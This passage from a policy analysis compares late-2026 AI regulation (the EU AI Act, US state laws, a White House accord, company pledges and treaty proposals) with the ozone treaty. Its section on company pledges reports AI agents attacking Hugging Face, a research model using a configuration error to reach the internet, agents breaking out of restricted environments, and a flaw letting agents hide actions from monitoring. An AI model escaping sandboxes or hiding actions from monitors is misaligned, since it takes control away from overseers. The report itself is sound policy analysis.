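| EU AI Act | Bans on a few uses; testing and reporting for large models | Yearly and four-yearly | Partial, for technical thresholds | Foreign companies must comply to sell in the EU |
| American state laws | Safety plans and incident reports | Yearly advice in California | None; changes need new laws | Companies based elsewhere must comply to operate there |
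| White House accord | Nothing binding | Reviews by company boards | None | None |
| Company policies | Each company's choice | Each company's choice | Immediate, in either direction | None |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act started with bans on a few practices the EU considered least acceptable, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. These bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Developers must document these models and summarise the data they trained them on. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

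The EU has instead delayed its duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that a new law had moved the start date for most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the rest from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had argued that technical standards needed by companies were not ready. The same law also tightened the rules by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

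Article 112 of the Act, as passed in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The ozone treaty also requires reviews at least every four years.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. This could be faster than adjusting the Montreal Protocol. But lowering the threshold would only bring more models under the same testing and reporting duties, because the Commission cannot use this power to cap training. It could also raise the threshold to cover fewer models.

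Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely begun. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further if necessary, by running its own evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

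Their open letter also points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The ozone treaty had the same weakness, which independent measurements of the air eventually exposed.

### State laws in America

California is the closest American example of starting small. After Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, the state passed a narrower law, SB 53, the next year. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for companies. The law also requires state officials to recommend updates every year.

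California is already considering a second step. On 18 November 2026 it published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The legislature has yet to act on them.

Other states have passed their own versions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest, because from 2028 it will also require a yearly independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*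 (July 2026).

Audits tighten the rules, since a published safety plan is of little use if nobody checks whether the company follows it. But the audits will begin two years after California's law took effect, and auditors will check only compliance, not whether a model is too dangerous to build. The tightening has also happened from one state to the next, so it depends on new legislatures going further than earlier ones. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) expects how California applies its law to influence other governments.

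A federal law could strengthen the states' rules or replace them with weaker ones. Congress is considering several proposals for mandatory audits, incident reports and tests before release, but has passed none. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, registered outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers and report certain serious, imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours.

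Under this bill the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster. The disaster would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The department would need a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

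This would let the federal government stop dangerous models, a power that no state audit provides. However, the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States could no longer tighten those rules on their own, as Illinois has done. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by contrast, leaves each country free to regulate more strictly than the treaty requires.

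### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported it under the headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would assess both, and an independent committee of the board would review the audits and ensure that problems are fixed.

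The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It also leaves out the rest of the AI industry. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. The firm thinks the accord moved away from that approach towards lighter regulation, because it relies on companies to police themselves.

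Officials have since made the promises more specific. They met the companies on 3 December and announced these dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place.
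- By the same day, it "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance.

Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but nobody has announced a penalty for missing them. The companies also choose their own auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported in September that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would be the most important tightening. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several companies under existing consumer law.

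### Company pledges and training pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its most demanding safety commitment, a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that paused alone could fall behind while others built the same systems, much as a country that restricted CFCs alone bore the cost while others kept emitting.

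A few months later, companies did pause some of their work because their own systems had escaped control. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

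OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

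The September pause gave OpenAI time to fix specific faults, and a brief halt can work well for that. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

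A company could take these pauses alone because 11 days reduced its lead only a little. Anthropic's abandoned pledge covered a much harder case, in which adequate safeguards might take months or years to develop, so the pauses do not show that the pledge was unnecessary.

Companies could reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing by doing it together. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. But an agreement between competitors can break the law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to avoid that. CFC users were able to work together on substitutes under an official treaty panel. Similar official backing would reduce the legal risk for AI companies.

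### Why some measures tightened and others loosened

Most of the tightening in late 2026 followed incidents. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and the training pauses were responses to AI systems breaking into places they were not supposed to reach. Politics may add pressure for tighter rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that AI will top the new Congress's agenda in January, with closer questioning of how companies test and monitor their models. This is a law firm's view, and Trump can still veto new laws.

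Competition and practical difficulty explain much of the loosening. Anthropic did not want to stop while rivals continued, and the EU had not finished the standards its high-risk duties depended on. The EU's delay was limited, because the duties for the most powerful models stayed in force and the law kept the high-risk duties but gave them new dates. A company, by contrast, can withdraw a voluntary pledge whenever it chooses.

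The parties to the ozone treaty scheduled reviews and cuts in advance, so tightening it depended less on the news. Most AI measures can be tightened only if someone wins a new political argument each time. That argument becomes harder to win after several months without a serious incident, even if models keep becoming more capable.

### What treaty proposals would limit

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, adopted in May 2024, resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985. Druzin and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI's risks, but note that its principles are deliberately general and do not address human extinction.

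*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a framework convention with a wide scope and specific duties where governments already agree. This would avoid the main weakness of the Vienna Convention, which set no limits. The convention would probably still begin with the easiest subjects, since governments agree least about frontier AI.

Other proposals would start with strict limits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) cites the world's move from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent for placing the most advanced AI research in one international body and forbidding it elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for universal membership, which it achieved, than for replacing a technology, because advanced AI has no known substitute comparable to HFCs.

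The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
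| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that would make frontier AI more capable | Restricted |

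The main ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties, low enough to cover training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and his co-authors set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and better algorithms will produce more capable systems with the same number of operations.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. At half that speed, they would need about four years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could hardly break the ban. But they could reach the monitoring rule's threshold of 10²² in about two weeks, so small clusters could still evade that rule.

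In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, Scher lists the Montreal Protocol among his precedents. But the proposal reverses the order of the ozone rules. The coalition would begin with a ban and relax it only when the dangers were under control, which follows Morone and Woodhouse's advice to prevent the worst outcome first. Governments would also have to accept the largest burden at the start, and according to the proposal, the political will for that does not yet exist.

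It therefore also sets out a staged route to the full agreement. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related draft on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, considers smaller first steps that would keep a later halt possible. It advises against them because its authors think the danger is already clear and doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

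### How the limits would change

Both drafts allow much faster tightening than the Montreal Protocol. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the training limits, the size of permitted chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would last 30 days and then need approval from an executive council.

The drafts differ over who could block a change. Scher and his colleagues would give the United States and China the first seats on the council, and each could veto a change. The draft on the book's website has a 15-member council that would decide by simple majority if it failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. A veto would make the treaty more attractive to the two countries whose participation matters most, and would protect strict limits from a hasty vote to weaken them. But it would also let either country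 block a necessary tightening, which would be less likely under a majority vote.

Regular reviews would supplement these emergency powers. The coalition led by the United States and China would hold a full conference every three years, while parties to the compute-cap treaty would hold one at least once a year to discuss changing its thresholds. Between conferences, the coalition's technical body could test permitted models to see whether the training limits were still low enough.

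A treaty that starts with a ban also needs rules for relaxing it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight sets of existing agreements, including the ozone treaties, and found none that specified in advance what would end the whole agreement. He considers several tests for allowing more powerful AI, each with weaknesses. Governments could wait for a period without AI incidents, for instance, but that would prove little about stronger models, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident.

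Tests of safeguards are also hard to turn into legal conditions. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government relying on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

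Finke instead adapts the two stages of the ozone agreements. The Vienna Convention postponed limits while countries did research. Finke would impose limits immediately and postpone the decision about relaxing them, because AI develops too fast to go unrestricted in the meantime. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

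That default is weaker than Montreal's. Countries that wanted to prevent the 50% CFC cut had to win a vote, whereas under Finke's plan those that wanted to keep the AI limits would have to get them extended. A powerful country could refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to end. Companies that expected this could spend the five years preparing for rapid growth afterwards.

### Leaving, or staying outside

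A limit that only some countries accept would mainly delay frontier AI. Scher and his colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing it, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others comply, another country would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. A treaty therefore needs to put countries that stay outside it at a disadvantage, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade restrictions.

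The book's website applies this idea to chips. Under its draft, sales of AI chips to members would normally be approved, and sales to everyone else would normally be refused. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep supplying new ones. Approval to sell these machines would depend partly on the risk of the buyer leaving. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the draft's commentary on this rule, warns that a country could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

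These restrictions would work best against countries that must import chips. Like Montreal's trade rules, they would put less pressure on a country that already had a large stock or its own factories. Members would keep supervised access to AI that the treaty considers safe, which gives smaller countries a reason to join. The proposals include no direct equivalent of the ozone fund's payments for converting factories.

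A member of the coalition proposed by Scher and his colleagues could leave with 12 months' notice. Members could still act against it, or any other country, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with trade sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the United Nations. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers or destroy data centres by military force. The Montreal Protocol never authorised anything comparable. A country that feared such an attack might hide its work or refuse to join the coalition.

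Finke would let a country leave with only four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before losing their lead. With 12 months' notice, the outsider might overtake them before they could leave.

A short notice period also makes it easier to withdraw on a weak excuse. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and other governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Finke would therefore omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. He assumes that breaking the treaty would mainly damage a country's reputation, which may not be enough to restrain a government that expects a decisive military advantage.
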